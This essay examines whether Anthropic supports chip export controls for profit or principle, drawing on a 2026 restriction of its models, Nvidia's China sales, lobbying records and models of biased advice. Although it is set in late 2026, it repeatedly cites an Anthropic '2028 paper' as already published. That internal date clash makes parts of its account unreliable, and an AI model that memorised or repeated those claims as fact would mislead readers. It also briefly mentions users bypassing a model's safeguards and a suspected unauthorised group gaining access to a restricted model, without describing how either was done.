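In mid-June 2026, about three days after Anthropic began selling its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department restricted it and the more closely guarded Mythos 5, using the same export powers it uses for chips. The order barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, so Anthropic suspended the models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings.

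The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official complained about how the company had responded to concerns over Fable 5. Semafor also reported that Anthropic had dismissed warnings that users could bypass the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competing models could find the same ones without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They argued that any model able to write secure code can also find flaws in code, so taking it away hurts defenders as well as attackers.

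Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much money it lost. At its average second-quarter pace, the whole company took in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If the two models would have supplied a tenth of that, the suspension cost about $240 million, which is less than chip controls would be worth in a quarter under the earlier assumptions. This estimate is probably too high, because customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime and the company had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra for it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* noted that the government had in effect shortened the period in which Anthropic subsidised its most expensive model.

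The precedent may do more harm than the suspension did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Axios that customers now had to wonder whether the government would cut off future models from any American lab, and called this "a big advantage to open models". Nobody can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded. Chorzempa also said that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and Huang makes a very similar argument about Huawei.

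The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic had confidentially submitted the first draft of its prospectus on 1 June, less than two weeks before it had to withdraw its best model. The company now warns investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models.

Some critics said that Anthropic had brought an AI export ban on itself by talking so much about danger. They could point to a Financial Times count of words in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026, reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Words related to risk, regulation or restrictions made up five in every 1,000 in material by Anthropic or Amodei, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

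By this count, Anthropic warns far more than its main competitor, but that does not establish that the warnings caused the order. Later that month the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had used such words about an eighth as often. OpenAI got milder treatment, a staged release instead of a forced withdrawal. Officials may have been reacting mainly to what the models could do, and Anthropic's reputation may have made things worse for the company.

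If Anthropic's warnings did contribute, they may have reduced its sales in June and helped its open-weight competitors. That would fit poorly with Sacks's argument that the company spreads fear to get rules that protect it, although a defender of the charge could answer that Anthropic wanted a different kind of regulation and miscalculated. The episode is weaker evidence about chip controls than about warnings, because the government already had the power to restrict models and the three chip bills would not extend it.

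### Other quarrels with the government

Anthropic's worst dispute with the administration is over military work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

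Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that its public positions and policy advocacy have drawn criticism from influential politicians. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences the company names, including investigations, rules applied to it selectively, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. Anthropic still expects to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

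These losses are real, but most of them do not come from Anthropic's position on chips. The Pentagon dispute would exist even if Anthropic had never commented on exports. Its support for state AI laws angered Sacks before he accused it of wanting licences for chips. A company that cared only about profit could have dropped all its unpopular positions and kept the one on chips, which has strong support in both parties and may well benefit the company overall. Anthropic's political losses are therefore better evidence that it will make sacrifices for some of its principles than that it supports chip controls on principle.

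The law also does not oblige Anthropic to seek only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could lawfully support a chip policy whether it lost or made the company money.

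### What Nvidia lost in China

Nvidia's interest is much easier to measure, because its annual reports give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong. The first US limits on its AI chips came in the autumn of 2022, during the financial year that ended in January 2023.

| Year to the end of January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26 percent |
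| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21 percent |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17 percent |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13 percent |

Nvidia's revenue from China was about 2.4 times as high in the second full year of controls as in the year before they began. Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just within the limits, and the AI boom raised demand for all of them. China's share of Nvidia's revenue still halved, because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

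The largest direct loss came in April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia could not easily sell the chip elsewhere, and it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it had already placed with suppliers. It was also unable to deliver another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge alone was more than three times the middle estimate of the controls' annual value to Anthropic.

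Nvidia has since recovered only a fraction of the business. Its best recent quarter included $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales, which at that rate would be less than $10 billion a year, and its forecasts now include nothing from China. In 2025, Huang put the Chinese AI chip market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia would not have won all of that even without US controls, because the Chinese government discourages purchases and Huawei is improving. But a tenth of it would still be $5 billion, close to the highest estimate for Anthropic at a 40 percent share of sales.

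As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, its lost sales in China overstate the harm to the company. It can sell most of those chips to other customers, and some chips sold elsewhere still end up serving Chinese companies through smuggling or overseas rental. But lost sales could also understate the harm, because annual reports don't show the customers Nvidia could lose outside China years from now if Huang is right that Chinese developers are learning to do without it.

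Illegal resale has become a separate risk for Nvidia. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and promised to cooperate with any government inquiry. He conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. He repeated that American technology should underlie the world's AI, but did not ask the senators for permission to sell to China.

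### Nvidia's interest in open models

Huang told the same committee that open models are important to "America's freedom to innovate". They also help Nvidia sell chips. When a bank pays Anthropic for access to Claude, Anthropic decides which chips to run it on, and often chooses Google's or Amazon's. If the bank downloads an open-weight model, it or its cloud provider will need hardware that runs the model with little effort, which usually means Nvidia's. Open models also make it cheaper to start an AI company, so they create more customers for chips.

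Nvidia has another reason to want many AI companies instead of a few. A few very large developers could bargain hard over prices or design their own chips, as Google already does, but a thousand smaller ones could not. Olson similarly says that Nvidia could sell a great many chips if Anthropic's competitors thrive, while Anthropic needs customers to believe that Claude is worth paying a lot more for.

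Nvidia therefore gains from the policies it favours through both chip sales to China and the free models that Chinese developers build with those chips. Cheap competition does reduce the value of Nvidia's stake in Anthropic. But that stake is a one-off investment of up to $10 billion, which is small compared with what Nvidia earns from chips, so it is unlikely to change the company's position.

### What officials stand to gain

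The US government has a share in Nvidia's sales to China, first through the 15 percent agreed for the H20 and then through the 25 percent tariff on the H200. If the tariff applied to the full price of the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold in one quarter, it raised about $600 million. This is a trivial sum for the federal budget, but officials who favour the sales can cite it as a benefit.

Sacks's private investments have attracted more attention. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (New York Times, 2025) counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers and said that he had sold or was selling most of his AI holdings. The newspaper objected that the public filings did not give the value of his remaining holdings or the dates of the sales.

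Sacks replied that his team had rebutted the accusations in detail during the reporting and that the published anecdotes did not support the headline. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules for part-time government employees and his service had cost him money.

Sacks may well have a financial interest in open models and in opposing model approvals, because a fund that owns hundreds of young software companies does well if AI models are cheap and startups face few rules. His interest in chip exports is harder to identify. Sending more chips to China could give those startups better free models to build on, but it could also raise what they pay for compute at home. The New York Times' count of his investments doesn't show which effect would be larger for the companies he owns.

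## Whether the labs' conduct fits the charge

The size of Anthropic's financial interest doesn't settle whether it is acting from profit or conviction. Its conduct is better evidence where the two motives would have led it to act differently. If Anthropic cared only about money, it would have started supporting chip controls at about the time Chinese models began to take its customers. Other companies that sell closed models would be asking for much the same rules, because they have much the same financial interest. Anthropic would offend its suppliers and the president only if the rules were worth more to it than their goodwill, and it would turn away paying customers only if it got something in return.

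### Before there was a Chinese competitor

Anthropic's founders appear to have asked for chip controls before they had a product to sell. The evidence comes from *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a column on the Chinese news site ifeng that cites a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. According to the book, Amodei and Clark wrote a memo in 2021 that proposed restricting exports of Nvidia's processors to China, and gave it to Ben Buchanan, then a White House official. Anthropic had raised its first $124 million in May of that year. It did not release Claude until 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded.

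The columnist is hostile to Anthropic and treats the memo as an early move in a five-year campaign against Nvidia. But the early date helps Anthropic's defence, so a hostile writer had little reason to invent it, though the claim still depends on one book.

Commercial self-interest could also explain the memo, but only if Anthropic was planning far ahead. Amodei and several colleagues had published the scaling laws in January 2020, so they knew that a developer with fewer chips would build weaker models. Chinese labs were already training large language models. But in its first year, Anthropic would have had to expect that it would survive, that a Chinese company would one day undercut it, and that the controls would still be in force when that happened.

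The memo took up an idea that security officials had already begun to debate. In March 2021 a US government commission on AI and national security recommended keeping China two generations behind in chipmaking, and working with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced machines. The commission's chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, soon became one of Anthropic's first investors.

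Some of Anthropic's policy staff also supported the controls before they worked there. Tarun Chhabra, who runs its national security policy, had worked on technology competition with China at Biden's National Security Council. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he traced the case for the controls to the disappearance of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, from public view, which he described as the end of any dissent or pushback. If Chinese companies cannot refuse their government, the army can use a chip sold to any of them. Chhabra's career suggests that he believes this, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that wanted the controls purely for profit would also hire people who believed in them and knew how to write them. Buchanan, who reportedly received the memo, later became an adviser to Anthropic.

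For several years, Anthropic lost very little by supporting export controls. When the White House asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed letting China have the leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Anthropic asked in its submission for limits on the H20, which was still legal to sell to China, but the general policy had hardly any opponents.

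The position became commercially riskier at the end of that year. Two weeks after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Chhabra asked the Senate to keep chips like the H200 out of China, and within another week President Trump approved their sale there. A company that had only been following the consensus could have gone quiet at this point, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei said in an interview at Davos in January that shipping the chips would be a "big mistake" with serious consequences for national security.

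Anthropic was defying the president and one of its largest suppliers, but its position had broad bipartisan support in Congress. The day after the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.

### The GAIN AI Act

The 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act shows that a company can want export limits without fearing the Chinese army. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the measure, and the Senate passed it in October as part of its defence bill. Before exporting an advanced chip to China, a chipmaker would have had to certify that American customers had been given the first chance to buy it. Suppose Nvidia had 100,000 chips ready and a Chinese company wanted all of them. An American cloud company with an unfilled order for 60,000 could have claimed those first, leaving Nvidia 40,000 to export.

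Microsoft publicly endorsed the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the bill. Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Anthropic also supported the bill and would have benefited in the same way. Sleepy argues that Anthropic wanted the law so that it could move up the queue and negotiate lower prices with Nvidia.

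That suspicion is reasonable, but it points to a different commercial motive from the one in the self-interest charge. Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act because it wanted chips, and presumably not to get rid of open-weight models, since it later coordinated the industry letter defending them. Anthropic could have wanted chips too, so its support for the bill is poor evidence that it was trying to hold back Chinese developers.

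Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and blamed the bill on AI "doomers". Huang said the bill would do more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. If American customers were getting all the chips they ordered, the bill would have blocked few sales. Nvidia's strong opposition would then be hard to explain, although the paperwork alone could have delayed exports. Congress dropped the measure in early December 2025.

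The three bills of 2026 would block, delay or track shipments, but unlike the GAIN AI Act, they would not give American buyers first claim on the chips. A chip shortage is therefore a weaker explanation for Anthropic's support of these bills than for its support of the GAIN AI Act.

### Why OpenAI and Google did not follow

In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) wrote to the House and Senate armed services committees and asked them to remove the three bills from the defence package. It argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets, and called an 18-month review period "an eternity". Anthropic then left ITI. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that the letter reflected a "broad consensus position" and that the members were "aligned", but Anthropic was still a member when ITI sent the letter, so the members were not entirely aligned.

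Anthropic gave up little by leaving ITI. It lost a share in the group's lobbying on other subjects, but if it had stayed, its dues would have helped pay for a campaign against a policy it supported. It would have had reason to leave whether its support for that policy was sincere or motivated by profit.

The fact that OpenAI and Google stayed is more informative. Both sell closed models that compete with Kimi K3, as Claude does. If the controls were an obvious way to protect such companies' sales, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should all want them. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Nvidia and its competitor AMD are the only American companies that gain from exporting AI chips to China. The article calls it surprising that more of the industry has not spoken up for Congress's limits.

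One explanation it offers is fear that Huang would punish critics when he decides who gets scarce chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't do this. OpenAI would have reason to be careful anyway, because Nvidia invested $30 billion in the company in February 2026. Google has less to fear from Nvidia because it designs its own chips. It also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so it would profit both directly and through that stake if Chinese models got worse. But Google's chips fall under export rules too, and the tracking that the Chip Security Act requires could add to its costs.

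OpenAI and Google might also be letting Anthropic do the unpopular work. Chip controls help every American developer of closed models, whichever one lobbies for them. A company that cared only about profit would prefer to let a competitor quarrel with Nvidia and the president while it also benefits. That could explain why OpenAI and Google have been silent, but it makes Anthropic's behaviour harder to explain, because Anthropic could have kept quiet too.

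Anthropic may have more at stake than Google or OpenAI. It earns much of its money from businesses that use Claude to write code, and K3 is strong at coding. Google has its advertising business, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users who have probably never compared token prices. When a policy would benefit several companies, the one with the most to gain is often the one that lobbies for it. So the difference between the labs counts against the idea that all sellers of closed models want chip controls for profit, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic does.

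### What OpenAI has asked for

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI came closer to asking for a ban on Chinese models than Anthropic has in any public proposal. It described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, and warned that Beijing could force the company to manipulate its models. It proposed sorting countries into tiers for the export of American AI, with China excluded. Countries in the top tier would have to ban Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI did not make clear whether the ban would cover open-weight models run on a user's own computers, which send no data to China.

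The timing fits a commercial motive well, since OpenAI made the proposal less than two months after DeepSeek's R1 became a free competitor to ChatGPT. OpenAI could also have had an honest reason, because R1's release made the danger seem more urgent to many people with no commercial stake.

OpenAI then moved in the other direction. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, and Altman told reporters he doubted that export controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. In 2026 OpenAI signed the letter defending open models and remained in an association that was opposing the chip bills.

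OpenAI earned nearly all its money from closed models throughout this time, yet its requests to the government changed, so selling closed models does not by itself determine what a company asks for. During the same period, OpenAI came to depend on Nvidia as an investor and planned large data centres abroad, which gave it reasons to want looser exports. Its record is therefore compatible with self-interest, but of a more complicated kind than Nvidia and Sacks describe.

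### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that route by refusing to serve any company more than half owned by companies based in China or other unsupported countries, wherever it operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Amodei put the amount at several hundred million.

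These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has not published the calculation behind them. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, or $5.7 billion a year at that pace. If the figures are right, a loss of $300 million would have been about 5 percent of that. The middle estimate of what the chip controls are worth to Anthropic was 2 percent of revenue, or about $110 million a year in 2025. So the company may have given up more by refusing these customers than it gained from the controls.

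The loss in profit would have been smaller than the loss in revenue, because serving the customers takes compute. If that compute cost half of what they paid, Anthropic gave up $150 million in profit. When chips are scarce, it can also use the freed capacity for other customers, and if some were already waiting, refusing the Chinese-owned ones might have cost it almost nothing after a few months.

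Anthropic also had business reasons for the rule, which protected its product as well as American security. A company cannot easily distill a model it is not allowed to use, and Anthropic mentioned distillation when it announced the change. It also said that Chinese-owned companies could use Claude to compete with American ones.

It could also win goodwill in Washington, since looking patriotic is worth money to a company that wants government contracts. Amodei tried to use it that way. In a public statement during the dispute with the Pentagon, he gave his figure as an example of Anthropic defending America's lead in AI at the expense of its own short-term interest.

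If Anthropic was seeking goodwill, it got little, as the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June restrictions on its models show. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials imposed the restrictions partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Although this information came from one unnamed person, it suggests another practical reason for the ownership rule, since an American AI company could face severe penalties if its models ended up in Chinese hands.

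Anthropic's reaction to the June order also bears on the charge. Anthropic supports strict export controls on Nvidia's product, but when the government applied the same powers to Anthropic's own, it complied but called the problem minor. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic finds export controls more convincing when they restrict another company's product. The two cases differ, because the June order also shut out people from allied countries, whereas Anthropic wants chip controls aimed mainly at China. If Anthropic objected to an order to cut off only Chinese users, that would be much stronger evidence of a double standard.

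### Donations and lobbying

Anthropic's largest known political gifts went to Public First, a network of groups run by two former congressmen, one from each party, that campaigns for AI safeguards and chip export controls. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to the network's non-profit arm. Sleepy reports a second gift of the same size later in the year, and $1 million from Amodei to the network's political action committee.

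Opponents of AI regulation had more to spend. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network campaigns mainly for light national rules on AI in place of state laws, so most of this money is relevant to Sacks's complaint about model regulation and not to chips. Brockman gave personally, but his donation is another sign that the leaders of closed labs do not all want the same things from the government.

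The sums spent on lobbying are much smaller. In 2025 Anthropic spent roughly $3 million to lobby the federal government, and Nvidia spent roughly $5 million. Money is also a poor measure of Nvidia's influence, because Huang can call the president. Olson describes him putting Trump on speakerphone at a conference, and credits him with deterring the president from regulating AI. By contrast, Trump has called Anthropic's leaders "leftwing nut jobs".

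The timing of some of Anthropic's spending looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, Amodei met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren, who afterwards announced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act with Banks. Anthropic spent the first $20 million on 12 February. But Warren and Banks had already sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025, so they did not need to be persuaded.

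The same is true of Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing at which Chhabra testified. In December 2025, before Public First had received anything from Anthropic, he proposed a law to freeze the chip controls in place for 30 months. The network's Republican arm later spent more than $260,000 on his re-election. The money supported a politician who already agreed with Anthropic, as is common in political spending, but it could still help keep him in office.

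Anthropic was slower to be open about the AI OVERWATCH Act. It declined to comment at the time of the committee vote in January 2026, although its lobbying disclosure for that quarter listed the bill. By September it supported the bill publicly. A company may have ordinary tactical reasons for keeping quiet, but the episode gives some support to a post Sacks shared in January, which accused Amodei of being secretly behind the bill.

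The size of the gifts does not reveal the motive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $40 million about every five hours. On the middle estimate, in which strict controls are worth $1.4 billion a year, the two gifts would pay for themselves within a year if they raised the chance of strict controls by three percentage points:

$40 million ÷ $1.4 billion ≈ 0.03

This assumes the money went entirely towards chip policy, which it did not. Still, either an investor who cared nothing for national security or someone who thought Chinese AI threatened democracy could have approved the spending.

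### The claims about Huang's removal

When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, after reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him, several writers claimed that Anthropic had engineered his resignation. 周掌柜's *Anthropic，围猎黄仁勋的幕后黑手* (2026), a Chinese column, named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as the probable instigators, citing unnamed contacts and a process of elimination. FintecDaily (2026) cited overlapping careers and donations, including $2,500 from Anthropic's political committee to a senator who later called for an investigation. In the United States, sundance (2026), in *Nvidia Hoax Fallout Continues*, accused Anthropic's supporters of staging a hoax to take control of AI.

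None of this is evidence that Anthropic planted the story. Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) reports that the Washington Post traced the espionage claim to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had turned ambiguous CIA material into a more forceful memo. It also reports that CNN found the intelligence agencies were unsure whether the claim was true. It is still unknown who gave the memo's contents to the press. *Who Wanted Jensen Huang Out?*, from The Watcher's Archive, a small site that reviews conspiracy theories, rates a coordinated removal as unproven.

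President Trump said his attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). After Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, Congress continued to investigate the allegations and the suspected diversion of chips to China (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The smuggling is a real problem regardless of who leaked the memo. Huang himself told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

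### What would tell the motives apart

The economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers made money when the legal shops were closed. Sleepy retells the story and concludes that Anthropic is both the Baptist and the bootlegger. This combination of conviction and self-interest fits the record better than greed alone does.

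The comparison with Baptists and bootleggers also explains why so much of the record is inconclusive. Both would leave an association that lobbied for Sunday opening, and both would give money to politicians who opposed Sunday opening. Anthropic's exit from ITI, its donations and its support for the GAIN AI Act similarly fit either motive. Its refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers is mostly inconclusive too, because it cost the company revenue but also made its models harder to copy.

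If Roose's account is right, the 2021 memo is the best evidence of a motive other than profit. Anthropic's public opposition to the H200 sales is weaker evidence of such a motive, since OpenAI and Google had similar reasons to object but left the argument to others. Neither rules out a later commercial motive, because someone who proposed the controls out of fear in 2021 could easily have noticed by 2026 that they were also good for business.

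Anthropic's behaviour as a public company may reveal more. Olson suggests that its founders might now reconsider their approach to Washington, since they have a duty to shareholders and Huang's friendship with the president has been so beneficial. Softening their position on chips would be evidence against their sincerity, but holding firm would prove little while the controls remain popular in Congress and Chinese models keep getting cheaper. A better test would come if the controls changed in a way that cost Anthropic money. For example, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would help design its own chips, and if it wants to sell them abroad, the rules it now supports for Nvidia will apply to it too.

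## How far an interested speaker should be discounted

Senators voting on the chip bills don't need to know why Anthropic backs the controls. They can assume it does so for profit and ask how much that should change their minds. Some critics treat the self-interest charge as refuting the case for the controls, which is a fallacy. Some use it to discount what Anthropic says about things only Anthropic can see, which can be sound. Others warn that a reasonable policy may contain details that serve Anthropic rather than security, a warning that needs its own evidence.

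### Why the charge cannot refute the argument

An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, distinguish several kinds. Some attack a person's character, while circumstantial ones accuse people of not practising what they preach. Anthropic's critics mostly use the bias argument, in which they claim that the speaker has something to gain. Krabbe and Walton note that this is almost the reverse of the circumstantial kind, because the objection is that a person's interests and opinions agree too well.

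In Krabbe and Walton's example, Wilma argues that reports of acid rain exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think his remark is useful, especially if Wilma had not disclosed her position, because she now has to offer more than her word. But they warn that listeners easily mistake such a remark for a refutation. Wilma could reply that people naturally expect this view from a coal director, but that an independent agency has just investigated and agrees with her. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic similarly takes its figure for Huawei's chip output from a Council on Foreign Relations study, so the figure does not depend on Anthropic's word, although Anthropic chose which study to cite.

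An objection that critics could raise whichever side a speaker took cannot show which side is right. If Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could still have asked why she worked for a coal company. Anthropic is in the same position. If it opposed the controls, critics could ask why a company so worried about Chinese AI wanted to please Nvidia, its supplier and shareholder. If Nvidia supported the controls, critics could ask why it had designed one chip after another to fall just within the limits.

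Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for testing such attacks, including whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility at all, and whether the critic concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker is less credible. A child whose parent smokes can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity in advising against smoking. But if the parent produces evidence of diseased lungs, that evidence is as good as it would be from a non-smoker.

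Even careful critics sometimes discount a speaker for irrelevant reasons. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding attacks the 2028 paper mostly on substance, but in a footnote he doubts that Anthropic is the right voice to complain about distillation, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude.

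### What an endorsement is worth

If a claim does rest on someone's word, probability theory gives a way to decide how much that word should count. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. A listener asks how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. For an endorsement of a policy, the rule is

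odds after = odds before × (chance of endorsement if sound ÷ chance of endorsement if unsound)

Suppose a senator starts at even odds that a policy is sound. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented for illustration.

| Who endorses the policy | Chance if it is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Senator's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert | 80 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |
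| A firm that profits from it | 95 percent | 80 percent | 54 percent |
| A firm that loses from it | 40 percent | 5 percent | 89 percent |

The expert is four times as likely to endorse the policy if it is sound than if it is unsound, so the endorsement raises the odds that it is sound from even to 4 to 1. The firm that profits would probably have endorsed the policy anyway, so its support raises the senator's confidence by only four percentage points. The firm that loses money seldom endorses the policy, and almost never when it is unsound, so its support is stronger evidence than the expert's.

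A firm's commercial interest in a policy removes most of the support its endorsement would otherwise add, but it doesn't turn the endorsement into evidence against the policy. That would be true only if the firm were more likely to endorse an unsound policy than a sound one. Hahn and colleagues describe such a speaker as a liar, whose statements should make listeners believe the opposite. Anthropic doesn't fit that description, since it stands to earn more from the controls if its security argument is right.

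The figures for the firm that profits correspond to a one in four chance that it judged the policy as the expert would, and a three in four chance that it would endorse the policy regardless. Evidence about Anthropic's motives, such as the reported 2021 memo, could raise the chance that its judgement is impartial. If that chance rose to one in two, the endorsement would raise the senator's belief from 50 to 60 percent. A good independent study may therefore matter more than prolonged argument about Amodei's sincerity.

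Repeated endorsements also add little. About eight endorsements from profiting firms would equal one from the expert, but only if each firm had reached its view independently. Several essays by the same chief executive are not independent, and neither are 270 signatures on a letter that Microsoft coordinated.

Nvidia's opposition should be discounted in the same way. If Nvidia would oppose the controls 95 percent of the time when they were unsound and 80 percent of the time when they were sound, its opposition would exactly cancel Anthropic's support and return the senator to even odds.

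An interested firm's position is most informative when it is unexpected. If the firm that profits declined to endorse the policy, the senator's belief should fall to 20 percent, just as it would if the expert had declined. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) makes this point about foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Calvert. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If Anthropic said that China could safely have Blackwell chips, or Nvidia said the opposite, officials should give the statement close attention.

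Neither company has gone that far, but both have made smaller statements against their interest. Smith noticed Huang's remark that Chinese researchers are "limited in compute", which deserves more weight than Huang's prepared claim that China has all the compute it needs. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei conceded that a ban on open-weight models would protect American companies from competition. The signatories of Nvidia's letter admitted that open weights carry risks, but this was less against their interest than it looks, because admitting what readers already accept does little harm to an argument and makes the rest of a letter more persuasive.

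### What an interested adviser can still convey

Even an adviser with a known bias can tell officials something useful, though not an exact figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different outcome. They found that the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the report can be more informative when their interests are closer.

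Suppose officials are choosing how strict to make the controls on a scale from 0 to 100, and consider every level equally likely to be best. A company knows the best level for the country but wants controls 10 points stricter. If officials believed the company's figure, it would add 10 to the best level. If they subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20, and so on, so they cannot trust any exact figure.

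The company can still credibly say "low" or "high" if both sides understand that the boundary is 30. Officials who hear "low" choose 15, the middle of the lower range, and officials who hear "high" choose 65. If the best level is 20, the company wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the best level is 50, it wants 60 and truthfully says "high". The boundary has to be 30 because at that best level the company wants 40, which is halfway between the officials' two choices.

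If the company wanted controls only 2 points stricter than the best level, it could credibly tell officials which of five ranges that level falls in. If the gap were 25 points or more, nothing it said would help them find the best level. Nobody knows how far Anthropic's ideal policy is from the country's, but officials have reason to be more suspicious of its precise figures than of the general direction of its advice. A company that gains from a longer lead than security requires would be tempted to ask for 24 months when 12 would be enough.

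This applies only to talk that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, contrasts such talk with work begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. A listener can learn from silence in that case. A company with impressive figures would publish them, and so would one with fairly good figures, to avoid suspicion that its figures were bad. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much a smaller chip supply would slow its research, which on this reasoning suggests that the effect is small. But the inference is weak, because a lab might also hide a large effect to avoid helping its competitors.

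Weak support can lower belief in a claim. Hahn, in work on people "damned by faint praise", treats this as reasonable when the listener expects that the speaker would have mentioned any stronger support. If a reference for James mentions only his punctuality and manners, an employer may doubt his ability. Companies with as much money and expertise as Anthropic and Nvidia should be able to find the best arguments for their positions, so their weak arguments count against them more than a stranger's would. Their commercial interest is not the reason for this discount.

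### When interest shapes sincere belief

Amodei may believe everything he says and still have found the case for the controls easier to accept because it suited his company. The same may be true of Huang and the case against them. The discount depends on how likely a firm would be to endorse an unsound policy, whether by lying or by convincing itself, so a speaker's sincerity leaves much of the discount in place.

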